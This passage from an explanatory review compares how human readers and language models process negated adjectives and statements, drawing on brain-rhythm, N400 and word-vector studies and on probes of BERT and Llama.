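To find out how "not" might weaken an adjective, Zuanazzi and colleagues looked at the beta rhythm, brain activity at about 12 to 30 cycles per second that earlier studies associate with holding back a movement. The rhythm was stronger for negated phrases than for affirmative ones during much of the first 690 ms after the adjective. They traced the slower part of the rhythm to areas on the left side of the brain involved in movement and touch. The faster part showed a similar pattern, but its location wasn't statistically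 significant.

They suggest that "not" may use the brain's general system for inhibition, even when the words have nothing to do with action. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The beta rhythm also changes with attention, surprise and several aspects of language processing, and people found negated phrases harder, as their slower answers show. A difference between averages also can't establish that the rhythm causes the lower decoding accuracy.

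Commands are more directly linked to movement. *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules* describes an experiment by Carolin Dudschig and Barbara Kaup in which the command "not right" first produced slight motor activity for moving right, then activity for the correct alternative. But this command leaves only one alternative, so the experiment can't show whether people would interpret "not" as a point halfway along a scale.

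### Does "not" arrive late?

The cursor's early drift seems to support two-stage accounts of comprehension, in which readers first understand the affirmative statement and then deny it. In one-stage, or incremental, accounts, readers use "not" as soon as they reach it. Much of the evidence concerns the N400, a dip in scalp voltage about 400 ms after a word. The dip is larger when the word is harder to fit into its context.

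In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) asked people to judge four kinds of sentences and found that the N400 at the last word didn't depend on "not".

| Example | Truth | Nouns related | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | True | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is a vehicle | False | No | Larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird | False | Yes | Smaller |
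| A sparrow is not a vehicle | True | No | Larger |

So the N400 depended on whether the nouns matched, not on whether the sentence was true. Bürger and colleagues' polarity-dependent direction also encodes a match that "not" doesn't change. Fischler and colleagues conclude that readers first compare the sparrow with the vehicle and process the negation afterwards. This would also explain the common finding that people take longer to accept a true negated sentence than to reject a false one.

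But people rarely say things like "a sparrow is not a vehicle." Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the difficulty came from how unnatural such sentences are. They had 30 students rate sentences for truth and for how natural they would sound in conversation, then measured the N400 in 24 other students. True negated sentences like "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" averaged 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, while ones like "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" averaged 1.9.

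In natural sentences, the false word ("isn't very safe") produced a larger N400 than the true one ("isn't very dangerous"). The difference was about as large as in affirmative sentences, so readers had evidently taken the "not" into account within 450 ms. In unnatural sentences, such as a denial that bulletproof vests are dangerous, true and false words after the negation produced similar responses. Few people believe that the vests are dangerous, so a reader learns very little from the denial.

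This is good evidence that readers can use "not" immediately, but it doesn't show that they always do. Nieuwland and Kuperberg point out that "robin" is much more closely associated with "bird" than with "tree", whereas the associations in their own sentences were probably more even. Strong associations may have dominated the response in the older experiment. Nieuwland and Kuperberg accept that readers may sometimes process negation in two stages.

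Later studies support both sides:

- In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm* (2008), people read a sentence and then saw a picture. "Not" affected the N400 only when they had 1.5 seconds between the two.
- *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which people only had to say whether a sentence had mentioned the objects in a picture. They still responded faster after false negated sentences than after true ones, so the pattern doesn't depend on having to judge truth.
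- *Informative Use of Negation* tested "not" while people guessed the meanings of invented words. The negation was highly informative there, yet the N400 didn't respond to it.

The last result doesn't fit Nieuwland and Kuperberg's explanation well. Predictability might explain it better, because a negation can be informative without making the next word easier to guess. *To predict or not to predict* (Spychalska, Haase and Werning, 2025) varied predictability, truth and negation in five experiments with pictures and sentences. The effect of truth on the N400 depended on whether people could predict the word, not on whether the sentence was negated. Negation did produce a separate, lasting shift in the voltage, so it may still need extra processing.

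Farshchi and Paradis (2025), in *Predictability effects in the processing of negation*, also found a smaller N400 for strongly expected adjectives in negated sentences. A conference poster by Farshchi (2026), *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts*, extends the claim from expected words to words that make a sentence false. "Not" may have some early effect even in sentences like those Fischler and colleagues used. *Multivariate pattern analysis of EEG reveals nuanced impact of negation* reports such an effect after analysing the pattern across many electrodes, which can reveal differences that an average hides.

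Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise in *Verifying Negative Sentences*. They argue that when a negated sentence has no context, readers imagine one in which the affirmative was at issue. Someone who reads "The star is not above the plus" may suppose that somebody thought it was. The affirmative would then come to mind early because readers are looking for the question the sentence answers, not because understanding "not" always takes two steps. This fits the experiments in which a suitable context reduces the delay, though it doesn't obviously explain the invented words.

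### Do word vectors put "not cold" in the middle?

If people use "not cold" for things between cold and hot, the difference might be visible in the contexts where the phrase appears. Aina, Bernardi and Fernández (2018), in *A distributional study of negated adjectives and antonyms*, trained word2vec on 2.7 billion words, treating "not cold" and similar phrases as single words. They then computed a score they call Shift:

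Shift = cos(not cold, hot) − cos(not cold, cold)

The score is positive when "not cold" is closer to "hot" and negative when it is closer to "cold". If "not" turned an adjective into its opposite, the score would be clearly positive.

| Type of opposite | Example | Average Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Different word, contrary | small, large | −0.18 |
| Different word, contradictory | dead, alive | −0.19 |
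| Prefix, "not" with the plain adjective | not similar | −0.03 |
| Prefix, "not" with the prefixed adjective | not unhappy | −0.06 |

The averages were all negative, so a negated adjective was typically closer to the original adjective than to its opposite. "Not unhappy" was closer to "unhappy" than to "happy", so "not" and "un-" didn't cancel out.

A negative Shift doesn't prove that a phrase lies between the two adjectives, because a vector on the far side of "cold" from "hot" would also have one. The nearest neighbours are better evidence. For "not small", they were "small", "smallish", "normal-sized", "largish" and "middle-sized", which suggests that the phrase lies between "small" and "large".

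But the same method puts "not dead" closest to "dead", with "half-dead" next and "alive" third. In a 2008 study that Aina's thesis describes, Tamar Fraenkel and Yaacov Schul found that people interpret "not dead" as closer to "alive" than they interpret "not small" as close to "large". The vectors showed no such difference between contradictories, such as "dead" and "alive", and contraries, such as "small" and "large". The comparison included only 28 contradictory cases, but Aina and colleagues reasonably conclude that the vectors reflect more than mitigation. People also use "not" to be polite or to correct an expectation, so "not dead" and "alive" can appear in different contexts even when they describe the same facts.

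For "not good", people ended with the cursor on the "bad" side of the middle. In Aina and colleagues' vectors, a negated adjective is generally closer to the original adjective than to its opposite, probably because phrases such as "not cold" appear in conversations about whether something is cold. The vectors therefore resemble people's first movements more than their final answers.

### Comparing readers with networks

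Both people and networks can still represent a concept when it is negated. In people, a decoder trained on "really good" still detects the adjective in "not good". In BERT, adding "not" barely changes the direction of a verb's vector. This similarity is real but not very specific, since any system that works out what "not good" means has to use "good" in some way.

In Llama, probes in early layers misclassify negated statements and probes in later layers get them right, much as the cursor moves the wrong way before it turns. This similarity isn't enough to match the stages, because a layer doesn't correspond to a fixed number of milliseconds and the measurements differ. The Llama probes used the hidden state after a complete factual statement, while the cursor followed a person's movement towards a point on a scale. MEG sensors add up the activity of vast numbers of brain cells, whereas a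 hidden state is an exact record of what a network computes at that point. The two fields also use the word "suppression" differently. Zuanazzi and colleagues use it to mean a weakening of the adjective's representation, while researchers who study language models use it to mean a lower score for particular output words.

The tests of people and of language models used different kinds of phrases, which affects the main result. "Good" and "bad" are contraries, so something "not good" can fall between them. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are contradictories, with nothing in between. A model that fully reverses its answer for the second sentence is therefore not handling negation differently from a person who rates "not good" as mediocre. Zuanazzi and colleagues tested only contraries and expect that pairs such as "dead" and "alive" might give different results. The comparison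 would be much fairer if people and language models rated the same phrases of both kinds on the same scale.
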